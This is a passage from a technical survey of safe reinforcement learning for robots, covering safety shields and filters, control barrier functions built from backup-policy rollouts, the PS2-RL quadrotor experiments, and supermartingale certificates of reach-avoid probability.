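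Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a safety violation. They also note that the environment and the shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so learning algorithms that converge on such processes still converge with the shield in place. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

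The guarantee holds only while the real system behaves as the model allows. The finite model is also difficult to build for a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings.

### Checking an action by value or by simulation

Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, apply filters directly to continuous systems. They first train a backup policy and a safety value function, using the kind of reachability learning that Fisac and colleagues introduced, and then build two filters from the policy and value function.

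The *value-based filter* looks up the learned safety value and overrides the policy if the value is too low. This takes only a network evaluation, but the network can overestimate or underestimate safety. If it overestimates, the filter lets a dangerous action through.

The *rollout-based filter* simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy. It allows the action only if the simulated robot nearly stops without a violation. This takes more computation and requires an accurate simulator, but errors in the backup policy can only make the filter too cautious, because it rejects any action after which the backup policy fails to stop the simulated robot safely.

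The rollout check also protects the robot at every later step. The filter allows an action only after finding a safe way to stop afterwards. If it rejects the next proposal, the robot follows the backup policy along the path the filter simulated for the last allowed action. Once the robot has stopped, it can stay where it is. This argument holds only if the robot can stop safely from its starting state and the simulation matches reality.

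### The filtered process and its theorem

Researchers have often assumed that a filter limits how good a policy can become. Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter does not. Their problem is to maximise the expected discounted reward subject to

$$\mathbb P\big[s_t\notin U\ \text{for all } t\big]=1,$$

where $U$ is the unsafe set. Let $\Omega$ be the largest control-invariant set outside $U$. In a state $s\in\Omega$, the set of safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains every action after which all possible next states lie in $\Omega$. A *perfect filter* is a function $\phi$ with two properties:

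$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ whenever } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

It always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe.

The *filtered process* treats the filter as part of the environment. If the learner proposes $a$, it receives the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$, and the next state is the one that follows from $\phi(s,a)$. The learner doesn't need to know that the filter exists. For this process, the theorem establishes three things:

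1. **Safety.** The system stays in $\Omega$ throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any policy that never fails.

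Safety follows from the definition of the filter. Convergence follows because the filtered process is itself an ordinary discounted problem, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' argument. The proof of optimality uses the fact that the filter's possible outputs in a state are exactly the safe actions. For any guess $V$ of the value function, it follows that

$$\sup_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

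The left side is the Bellman update for the filtered process, and the right side is the update for the original problem with only safe actions allowed. The update is a contraction, so both problems have the same unique optimal value function.

For example, suppose a robot earns 5 for driving fast, 3 for driving slowly and 0 for braking, and only these immediate rewards count. Driving fast leads to a doomed state, so the filter replaces it with braking. A policy trained behind the filter therefore earns 0 when it proposes driving fast, and it learns to drive slowly, which is the best safe choice. A policy trained without the filter would still propose driving fast, and behind the filter it would earn 0.

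### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested both filters on a simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

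The filtered policies were trained with SAC. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run and cut off future reward. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost.

With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in either task during training. With the value filter it had some, but fewer than with either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

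On Goal, both filtered policies matched the return of unfiltered SAC. CPO was far behind after 100,000 steps but caught up with more training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped on Circle because an unfiltered learner often hits the wall while trying to go fast, whereas on Goal the direct route is often unobstructed.

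The higher return on Circle is evidence about learning speed, not about the theorem. Unfiltered SAC could in principle have learned the same safe driving and earned the same reward, so its lower return means it had not found the best policy.

The count of zero violations also covers only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues trained the safety policy beforehand for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. In a simulator, this earlier training takes only computing time. On a real robot, the safety policy would have to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator that closely matches the robot. One filter can serve many tasks, though, as long as the dynamics and the unsafe set stay the same.

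*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had already treated a safety component as part of the environment. The policy picks a nearby subgoal, and a planner looks for a path to it around the obstacles. On two difficult Safety Gym tasks in which a robot pushes a box, the method succeeded in over half the runs, about 20 times as often as the strongest competing methods with similar safety. It had almost no safety violations in testing but some in training, when the researchers used a version of the planner that needed less computation.

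### What a perfect filter requires

Neither filter in these experiments is perfect in the theorem's sense. The value filter can allow unsafe actions, so even the theorem's safety part does not apply to it. The rollout filter is safe if the simulator is accurate, but it rejects every action after which its backup policy cannot stop within 100 steps, even if a better backup policy could. By the same argument as in the proof, the learner can reach the best return among policies that stay within the states this backup policy can handle. The loss in return depends on the quality of the backup policy.

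The convergence part of the theorem also depends on the conditions of the original convergence proofs, such as enough exploration. Those proofs cover methods like tabular Q-learning, but the experiments used neural networks. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect filter adds no new obstacle to convergence, but it doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

Every run must also start in $\Omega$. From a doomed state no action is safe, so the definition of a perfect filter doesn't say what to do. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, address this gap with a filter network that trains on the loss

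$$\|a'-a\|^2+\lambda\,\max\{0,\;Q_h(s,a')+\delta\}.$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $a'$ is the filter's output, $\delta$ is a safety margin, and $Q_h$ is a learned estimate of the worst violation that will follow. If a safe action exists, the filter searches for one close to the proposal. If none exists, a large $\lambda$ directs the search toward the action with the least predicted harm. An exact minimiser would come within $D^2/\lambda$ of the lowest predicted harm, where $D$ is the largest distance between two actions. With $D=2$ and $\lambda=100$, this gap is at most 0.04.

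Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that must keep its whole body away from a person. While walking, the robot stayed clear 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. After a strong push, when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear, it learned to fall away from the person. They apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to a perfect version of their filter but state that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of the learned filter.

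Random disturbances can leave $\Omega$ empty. An action counts as safe only if every possible next state, however unlikely, is in $\Omega$. If Gaussian noise acts on the car's position, a single step can in theory move it any distance, including into the wall. No action is then safe from any state, so there is no state to which the theorem applies. Engineers therefore usually assume a limit on the size of the disturbances. The guarantee then covers only disturbances within that limit, and raising the limit shrinks the safe set.

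### Safe robots that never arrive

The filter keeps the robot out of the unsafe set but doesn't ensure that it reaches the goal. If a policy outputs an action that would drive the robot forward into an obstacle, the filter replaces that action with a stop. The state doesn't change, so a deterministic policy outputs the same action again and the robot stays there forever.

Training with the filter removes this deadlock only if the reward makes a detour worthwhile. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses 1 for every metre it moves away, and an obstacle blocks its path 2 m from the goal. Going around the obstacle loses 3 at first and gains 5 about 60 steps later. At $\gamma=0.99$ the later gain is worth only 2.7, so stopping forever is the optimal policy and satisfies all three parts of the theorem. A bonus of 1 for reaching the goal would make the detour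 better. Oh et al. include such a bonus in their Goal task, but they report returns rather than how often the car reached the goal.

In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) counted how often the robot reached its goal. Their policy chooses short motion plans that all end with braking. Before the robot follows a plan, the filter computes a region that contains every position the robot could occupy, allowing for tracking errors. If this region touches an obstacle, the filter searches a set of sampled plans for the safe one closest to the policy's choice. If it finds none, the robot continues its previous plan and brakes.

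In the test, a simulated drone made 500 flights through a 100 m tunnel with randomly placed obstacles. The table compares the filtered policy with a hand-tuned safe planner and a learned policy without a filter.

| Method | Reached the goal | Stopped safely | Collided | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with filter | 83.4% | 16.6% | 0% | −63 |
| Hand-tuned safe planner | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0% | −55 |
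| Learned policy without filter | 0% | 0% | 100% | −212 |

The filtered policy never collided, but about one flight in six ended short of the goal. The hand-tuned planner earned more reward but reached the goal less often, so reward was a poor measure of success at reaching it. The unfiltered policy learned to crash early because it accumulated negative reward for as long as it flew. In an easier lane-change task, a filtered car reached the goal in all 500 runs.

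A filter that keeps the system safe forever can block behaviour that would reach the goal without first entering the unsafe set. In Hsu and colleagues' intersection example, some states are in the reach-avoid set but not in $\Omega$, so a perfect filter never lets the car enter them.

### Oscillation and slow learning

Earlier studies of filters in control systems found that a policy can repeatedly propose unsafe actions and trigger the filter each time. Control then keeps switching between the policy and the filter, which engineers call *chattering*. The usual conclusion was that the policy has to account for the filter.

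Oh and colleagues reply that training the policy with the filter in place is enough. The learner then experiences the consequences of each override and avoids those that reduce its reward. But the theorem doesn't imply that the policy will avoid overrides that leave its reward unchanged. If chattering wears out the brakes and the reward doesn't include wear, the optimal policy may still chatter.

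The theorem also describes only the end result of training, not how long it takes. Alshiekh and colleagues found faster learning with a shield in most of their tests, and Oh and colleagues found the same on Circle. Both groups attribute at least part of the gain to the actions the filter corrects or removes. Neither proves that a filter speeds up learning in general.

### Removing the filter after training

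A policy trained with a safety filter may depend on it. When the filter replaces an unsafe action, the policy receives the same reward as if it had proposed the replacement itself, so the reward does not favor proposing the safe action.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies and tested them with and without their filters. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In some training runs, the learner received a small penalty whenever the filter intervened. The table shows average success rates for policies trained with PPO and a filter that simulates a backup controller.

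| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | With or without | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Policies depended strongly on the filter in the two-dimensional docking task but not at all in the pendulum task. Dependence also varied with the random seed within a task. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence and that a penalty makes it less likely. When they tested policies without a filter, those trained without one and penalized for violations were consistently among the best.

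*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts the policy's dependence on the filter, arguing that it does no harm if the filter stays on. Oh and colleagues' theorem also assumes the filter stays on, since it covers only the policy and filter together. Penalizing the filter's interventions changes the reward, so the optimal policy for the new reward may not be optimal for the original task.

### A recovery shield for unknown dynamics

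A rollout filter needs a model to simulate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn this model during training. They use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value along with its uncertainty, to predict how the state will change in the next step. The uncertainty is large where there is little data.

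The method starts with a simple linear backup policy and a control-invariant set in which this policy keeps the system safe. To check an action, the shield predicts the state after that action and then after each of $N$ steps of the backup policy. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

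If the check at each step $t$ fails with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, the probability of a violation during a run is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$. With $\varepsilon_t=0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, the sum is 0.1, so the run is safe with probability at least 90%. A check that uses random simulations would need about 46,000 of them per action to establish the 0.0001 bound with 99% confidence.

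The bound holds for every starting state in the invariant set, but it relies on several assumptions. The Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates must be accurate, which they were not early in training, when some violations occurred. The true distribution of predicted states must also be close to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this and found it broadly true for balancing a pole on a cart, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks the tests rejected it at every prediction step from the 12th to the 20th. The rejections mean that an assumption of the proof isn't strictly met in those tasks, but they don't show that the bound fails, because with 5,000 samples such tests can detect even small deviations.

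By the end of training, the shielded policy was safe in every test run on all ten tasks, but the policy without its shield was still unsafe. On seven tasks, the method had or tied for the highest return among methods without violations, even though two competitors knew the exact dynamics and ran without noise.

On one of the cart tasks, where the cart earns reward for moving at a target speed, the shielded policy's return was 31. The better of the two competitors with exact dynamics earned 65, also without violations, so the safety requirement does not explain all of the shortfall.

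The shield was most restrictive on a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables. It intervened at every step, and the robot earned 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, all from the bonus for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup controller and the size of the verified invariant set, and say that finding large enough sets for such robots is an open problem.

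## A quadrotor policy with a built-in barrier function

Goodall and Belardinelli's hopping robot never moved forward, partly because the set of states in which its shield could guarantee safety was too small. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) enlarge such a set by learning the backup policy that defines it. Their method, PS2-RL, also makes the safety check the last layer of the policy network, so the policy trains with the check in place. In their hardest test, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to fly a loop under a low ceiling.

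Although the check applies to one action at a time, it can guarantee safety for a whole trajectory. As with a perfect filter, every allowed action keeps the state in a control-invariant set, where another allowed action always exists. A barrier function expresses this condition as an inequality that a computer can check at each moment.

### The condition for the braking car

For the car that brakes at up to 5 m/s², let

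$$h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{10}.$$

This is the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after an emergency stop. If the car brakes at rate $b$, its distance shrinks at rate $v$ and its speed at rate $b$, so

$$\dot h=-v+\frac{v}{5}\,b .$$

The barrier condition is $\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0$, where $\alpha$ is a rate constant. It limits how fast the margin $h$ may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. It follows that $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a positive margin never reaches zero. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the condition becomes

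$$b\;\ge\;5\Big(1-\frac{h}{v}\Big).$$

At 10 m/s, the car must brake as follows:

| Distance to the wall | Margin $h$ | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 (it may coast) |
| 15 m | 5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | 4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² |

The required braking never exceeds 5 m/s² while $h\ge 0$, so the brakes can always deliver it. At $h=0$, full braking stops the car just as it touches the wall, but a car that starts with $h>0$ never reaches $h=0$.

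This condition is stricter than the filter in the previous section, which let the same car coast at 11.5 m. At that distance, this condition would require the car to brake at 4.25 m/s² or more, but braking builds up gradually instead of starting at full force. A larger rate constant allows later braking. With $\alpha=5$, the car could still coast at 12 m.

### Why the distance to the wall is not enough

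Using the seemingly simpler $h_0=d$, the distance itself, can lead to a crash because the resulting condition does not include the braking rate. The distance changes at a rate of $-v$, so the condition is $v\le\alpha d$. With $\alpha=2$, a car at 10 m/s may coast until it is 5 m from the wall. To keep satisfying the condition from there, it would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can do, so it crashes.

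A small enough rate constant avoids the crash. With $\alpha=0.5$ and speeds up to 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² is always enough. But at 10 m/s the condition then rejects every start closer than 20 m, although the car can stop from just over 10 m. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) use a similar example in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* and warn that such shortcuts depend on tuning and carry no guarantee outside the cases tested.

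The stopping-distance formula works because it describes a control-invariant set. Finding such a set is hard for more complicated machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which describes barrier functions on an F-16 test jet, notes that systematic constructions exist when the controls have no limits, but that limits make the problem quite difficult.

Earlier work on learning with barrier functions had the same problem. Control engineers had used barrier functions for adaptive cruise control by 2014, and by 2019 Cheng and colleagues had combined them with reinforcement learning. Some researchers then trained networks to act as barrier functions, but a network can be wrong at states where nobody has checked it. Verified alternatives do not scale well. Methods that search for a polynomial barrier function can handle more state variables than Hamilton-Jacobi solvers but, according to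 Chen and colleagues, only up to about eight to ten.

### A barrier function made of rollouts

Chen and colleagues explain how a backup policy can define the set instead. The designer needs a small *base set* that is known to be control-invariant, a backup policy and a time horizon $T$. Let $\Phi(x,\tau)$ be the state that the backup policy reaches from $x$ after $\tau$ seconds. Let $h_S$ be non-negative on the permitted states and $h_B$ non-negative on the base set. The *backup barrier function* is

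$$h(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T}h_S\big(\Phi(x,\tau)\big),\;\;h_B\big(\Phi(x,T)\big)\Big\}.$$

The barrier function is non-negative exactly when the backup policy's rollout stays among the permitted states and ends in the base set. The states where it is non-negative form a control-invariant set, because the backup policy can take the system from any of them to the base set and hold it there.

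For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the base set contains the states where the car is stopped in front of the wall. The smallest distance during the rollout is $d-v^2/10$, so the construction reproduces the earlier formula.

A minimum is awkward to differentiate, so Chen and colleagues impose the barrier condition separately at every time $\tau$ of the rollout. In the car example, suppose the car brakes at $b$ instead of 5 for a brief moment $\delta$. It is then faster by $(5-b)\delta$, and $\tau$ seconds later it will be closer to the wall by $(5-b)\tau\delta$. The condition is therefore

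$$-(5-b)\,\tau+\alpha\,h_S\big(\Phi(x,\tau)\big)\ge 0 .$$

At 12 m and 10 m/s with $\alpha=1$, the car would be 4.5 m from the wall one second into an emergency stop, so this check requires only 0.5 m/s² of braking. After two seconds it would be 2 m away, which requires 4 m/s². The strictest check sets the required braking, which matches the table. A one-second horizon would have missed most of this requirement.

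If the car brakes fully, the first term is zero and every check passes. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the backup policy's own action is allowed from any state in the set, so there is always at least one allowed action, even when the actuators have limits.

This construction also means that a learned backup policy needs no separate certification. As with a rollout-based filter, the policy's errors only make the system more cautious, because the set excludes every state from which the policy's rollout fails. The base set does need a proof, because a finite rollout can't show that a controller will keep the system there forever.

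The quality of the backup policy still matters a great deal. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues' first backup policy gave a clearly smaller set than a Hamilton-Jacobi solver did, while a more aggressive policy gave almost the same set as the solver. Engineers usually design backup policies by hand, but PS2-RL learns them.

### How PS2-RL learns the backup policy

The base set in PS2-RL is a small ellipsoid around an equilibrium, such as a steady hover. The dynamics there are nearly linear, so a standard linear controller can hold the system near the equilibrium. Yun and colleagues prove that a small enough ellipsoid is control-invariant, contains no unsafe state and needs no more control than the actuators can supply. They check the actuator and safety limits for the ellipsoids in their experiments, but do not show by calculation that ellipsoids of that size are invariant under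 the full nonlinear dynamics.

Outside the ellipsoid, a network controls the quadrotor. It learns a reach-avoid task whose goal is the base set, with the same discounted success-or-failure target as the direct approach that Pan and colleagues compared with their own. With a discount factor of $\beta$, the exact value is $\beta^N$ if the system arrives safely after $N$ steps and 0 if it fails. Discounting therefore favours fast arrival but keeps the value positive for every state from which safe arrival is possible. In the quadrotor task, $\beta$ is 0.99 and the horizon is 100 steps, so a run that arrives on the last step still has a value of 0.37.

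Yun and colleagues argue that this target is easier to train on than Hsu and colleagues' margins, which are sensitive to how the designer scales them. They also make training easier by starting near the base set and moving to harder states as the success rate improves.

The training objective is only a proxy for the size of the invariant set. It rewards a run that arrives just after the deadline almost as much as one that arrives just before it, but only the earlier run adds a state to the set.

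### Projecting every action during training

After this first phase, Yun and colleagues freeze the backup policy and train a second network for the actual task. At each step, a *projection layer* replaces the network's output $\pi(x)$ with the closest allowed action:

$$u=\arg\min_{u'}\;\|u'-\pi(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad u'\in K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the set of actions that satisfy all the barrier conditions and the actuator limits.

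The calculation is fast because the method assumes *control-affine* dynamics, $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, in which the action enters linearly. Each condition is then a linear inequality in the action, as it was for the car's braking rate. The quadrotor has 110 inequalities in four unknowns, of which 101 come from the rollout, one from the base set and eight from the actuator limits. A standard quadratic program solver solves the resulting problem in well under a millisecond.

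The filters in the previous section acted as part of the environment, so the learner could only observe their effects. PS2-RL instead differentiates through the solver, so training can use how a change in the network's output would change the executed action. This would add little for the car. If the network outputs 1 m/s² and the layer returns 4, a slightly different output still gives 4, so the exact derivative is zero. A quadrotor has four controls, and an active condition usually removes only one direction of change, so the network can still learn how to improve the action in the others.

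Yun and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large network combined with the layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous policy that always chooses allowed actions. The best such policy may still be worse than the best safe policy, because the backup policy and the rate constants rule out some safe behaviour.

### Lane keeping and a loop under a ceiling

In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle with three state variables had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of a lane and within 60° of the lane's direction. It was rewarded for following a curve that swings 2.5 m to each side, so tracking the curve perfectly would break the 1.8 m limit. The base set was a small region around driving straight down the middle at 5 m/s.

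The quadrotor has ten state variables: three for position, three for velocity and four for orientation. It had to follow a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 m while doing a full flip. The top of the loop is at 3.5 m, which is above the 3 m ceiling.

Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every policy on 1,000 runs. They report tracking errors instead of returns. The table gives the typical error over the ten policies and the share of all runs that had no violation.

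| Method | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe runs | Loop: position error | Loop: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, large penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| CBF-RL | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
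| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

On both tasks, PS2-RL with a learned backup policy had the lowest error among the methods without violations. No safe policy could reach zero error. Even a vehicle that followed the curve wherever the lane allowed, and otherwise kept to the lane's edge, would have a sideways error of about 0.35 m, or about 0.19 m for the loop.

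On the lane task, the learned version had a larger speed error than the hand-designed one, 0.80 m/s against 0.43 m/s. But its sideways error was smaller, and the reward penalizes squared sideways error about 19 times as heavily as squared speed error, so its weighted tracking error was still roughly a third of the hand-designed version's.

CBF-RL filters actions with an ordinary barrier function during both training and use. No one can compute an exact barrier function for a system like the quadrotor, so Yun and colleagues built one from successive derivatives of altitude. Thrust affects the second derivative, but the turning rates appear only in higher ones, so the resulting condition constrains thrust alone. A rollout also accounts for turning, because turning now changes the thrust's direction later, and therefore the drone's altitude half a second from now.

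Some of the other comparisons are weaker than they look. The baselines mostly used PS2-RL's own training settings, which may not suit them. Constrained policy optimisation had an error of 10.62 m on a loop only 3 m across, which suggests that it had not learned the task. Model predictive shielding is a rollout-based filter, so its violations on the lane task are surprising. Yun and colleagues suspect that rapid switching between its controllers caused them. The starting states may also have contributed, because the sampler accepted only those from which PS2-RL's backup policy could recover, and the shield used a different recovery policy.

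### What the learned backup policy and the layer contributed

On the lane task, the learned backup policy could safely reach the base set within one second from 32.6% of the states on a grid, compared with 22.7% for the hand-designed policy. In a separate study with a three-second horizon, a newly trained backup policy covered 98.2% of the largest possible invariant set, measured at a speed of 5 m/s. That figure does not apply to the policy in the tracking test, which had the shorter horizon.

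For the quadrotor, a grid over ten variables would be impractical, so Yun and colleagues sampled states near the flights of an unconstrained policy. The learned policy recovered from 84% of these states and the hand-designed one from 60%. For states just below the ceiling, the shares were 69.3% and 35.5%. The task had no floor, so a recovery that passed below ground level would count as safe.

To isolate the layer's effects, the researchers took the best of the ten quadrotor policies and switched its layer off. The quadrotor then broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 runs, by 0.49 m on average, which is almost exactly the height of the loop's top above the ceiling. The network had evidently learned to follow the full loop, with the layer flattening the top. When the researchers added the layer to a policy trained without it, every run was safe, but the errors were larger. Training with the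 layer had cut the position, velocity and orientation errors by 41% to 45%.

Adding two side walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312. All runs remained safe, and the position error rose to 0.74 m. Training took only about 13% longer.

| | Lane keeping | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Training the backup policy | 14 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Training the task policy | 4.35 hours | 12.75 hours |
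| Computing one action | 0.34 ms | 0.62 ms |
| Time available per action | 50 ms | 20 ms |

These times are for a single graphics processor. The amount of computation in the rollout grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than a grid, which grows exponentially.

### Where the guarantee could fail

If the assumptions hold, the layer keeps the quadrotor safe indefinitely from every starting state in the invariant set, even if the task network is untrained.

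The strongest assumption is that the dynamics are known exactly and contain no randomness. The experiments satisfy it because the layer and the simulator use the same equations, so the 100% safety rates are weak evidence of how safe a real drone would be in gusty air. Yun and colleagues leave hardware tests and uncertain dynamics to future work. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) and *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extend the underlying construction to uncertain dynamics, but without the learned policies. For simulators that are not control-affine, Yun and colleagues propose linear approximations with extra margins, but the exact guarantee no longer directly applies.

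The derivation also assumes that a rollout changes smoothly with its starting state. The backup policy switches from a network to a linear controller at the edge of the base set, and the proof does not cover the case where the two output different actions there.

In practice the layer checks the rollout at only finitely many times. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that this makes the accepted set larger than the true one, since a rollout might touch an obstacle between two checks. Chen and colleagues note that the error is bounded if the rollout cannot change too fast. A designer could subtract that bound as a margin, but the conditions in PS2-RL include no such margin.

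A similar gap arises because the controller updates its action only at fixed intervals and holds it in between. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) states that satisfying the barrier condition only at the update times does not guarantee safety. For example, suppose the braking car is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, so $h=0.5$, and $\alpha$ is 20 per second. Coasting gives $\dot h=-10$, which exactly meets the condition, but after coasting for 0.1 s the car is 9.5 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. With $\alpha=1$, a car that only coasts or brakes keeps at least 90% of its margin over each 0.1 s step.

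Yun and colleagues say that a sufficiently fast control rate closes this gap, but they do not calculate the rate their systems need. Their theorem adds this condition only for the time between control instants. But in the car example, the car has left its safe set by the next control instant, so the condition matters there too. Their rate constants of 2 and 4 per second are low compared with 20 or 50 updates per second, which makes such a failure less likely. The tests checked only the sampled states, and at its starting speed of 4.5 m/s, the quadrotor covers 9 cm between samples.

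Other researchers have worked out what a strict guarantee requires. In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), the condition compares $h$ at consecutive control instants and adds a margin large enough to cover any dip in $h$ between them. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) derives a limit on how long each step can last for robots moving among obstacles in a plane. The limit is about 0.62 s when both of its rate constants are 1 per second, and about 0.15 s when both are 4 per second. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the invariant set with a backup policy that updates only at the control instants, so the rollout matches what the machine can do.

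### Arrival is left to the reward

PS2-RL guarantees only that the system avoids the unsafe set. Neither experiment has a goal region, and a quadrotor that hovered forever would satisfy every condition. Whether the system reaches a goal depends on the reward and on what the backup policy allows.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how a backup barrier function can keep a robot from reaching its goal. Their simulated robot has to reach the end of a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge is a pocket in the side wall, and the backup policy drives the robot there. With a backup barrier function, the robot retreated whenever the obstacle approached and did not reach the goal. Another filter, gatekeeper, checks whether switching to the backup policy would be safe at any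 moment in the next ten seconds. With this filter, the robot hid in the pocket once, then left it and reached the goal.

That test used a fixed, hand-written controller. A policy trained through a projection layer might learn better timing, but only if some route to the goal stays entirely inside the backup policy's invariant set.

The construction can guarantee arrival if the designer places the base set inside the goal region. From every state in the invariant set, the backup policy reaches the base set within the horizon $T$ without entering the unsafe set, so it meets the reach-avoid requirement. The task policy could pursue its reward until a chosen deadline and then hand over to the backup policy, which would reach the goal at most $T$ seconds later and stay there. The drawback is that every starting state must lie within $T$ seconds of the goal, and $T$ was one second in the lane experiment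 and two seconds for the quadrotor.

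## Proving a success probability with a supermartingale

Yun and colleagues' guarantee covers only systems without randomness. With random disturbances, the policy must reach the goal without first entering the unsafe set, with probability at least $p$ from every state in the initial set. Pan and colleagues use networks to estimate such probabilities during training, but do not verify the networks afterwards. Žikelić and colleagues train a second network alongside the policy, then use a program to check whether that network satisfies a few inequalities at every state in a bounded region. If it does, the policy meets the requirement, with no time limit.

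### Four conditions on one function

The system moves in discrete steps, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t),\omega_t)$. The disturbance $\omega_t$ is random and comes from the same known distribution at every step. The certificate is a continuous function $V$ of the state, which Žikelić and colleagues call a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. For some constant $\varepsilon>0$, it must satisfy four conditions:

1. $V(x)\ge 0$ at every state.
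2. $V(x)\le 1$ at every state in the initial set.
3. $V(x)\ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ at every state in the unsafe set.
4. $\mathbb E_\omega\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))\big]\le V(x)-\varepsilon$ at every state outside the goal region where $V(x)\le\frac{1}{1-p}$.

$V$ works as a danger level. With $p=0.9$, it is at most 1 at the start and at least 10 in the unsafe set, so a run can fail only if $V$ rises at least tenfold even though it tends to decrease. An unlucky step may raise $V$, because only the average over the disturbances has to decrease. This is the main difference from a Lyapunov function, the classical tool for proving that a system without randomness settles down, which must decrease at every step.

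For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of cells. Each step takes it one cell closer to the goal with probability 0.8 and one cell further away with probability 0.2. It starts one cell from the goal, and the cell at distance 5 is unsafe. Let $V=3^{\,d-1}$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal.

| Distance $d$ | $V$ now | Average $V$ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
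| 3 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 27 | 23.4 |
| 5 (unsafe) | 81 | – |

A step toward the goal divides $V$ by 3 and a step away multiplies it by 3, so the average after one step is $0.8\cdot V/3+0.2\cdot 3V\approx 0.87V$. The average drop is smallest at the start, where it is about 0.13, so we can use 0.13 as $\varepsilon$. The unsafe cell has $V=81$. Setting $\frac{1}{1-p}=81$ gives $p=1-\frac1{81}$, so the robot succeeds with probability at least $1-\frac1{81}$, or about 98.8%.

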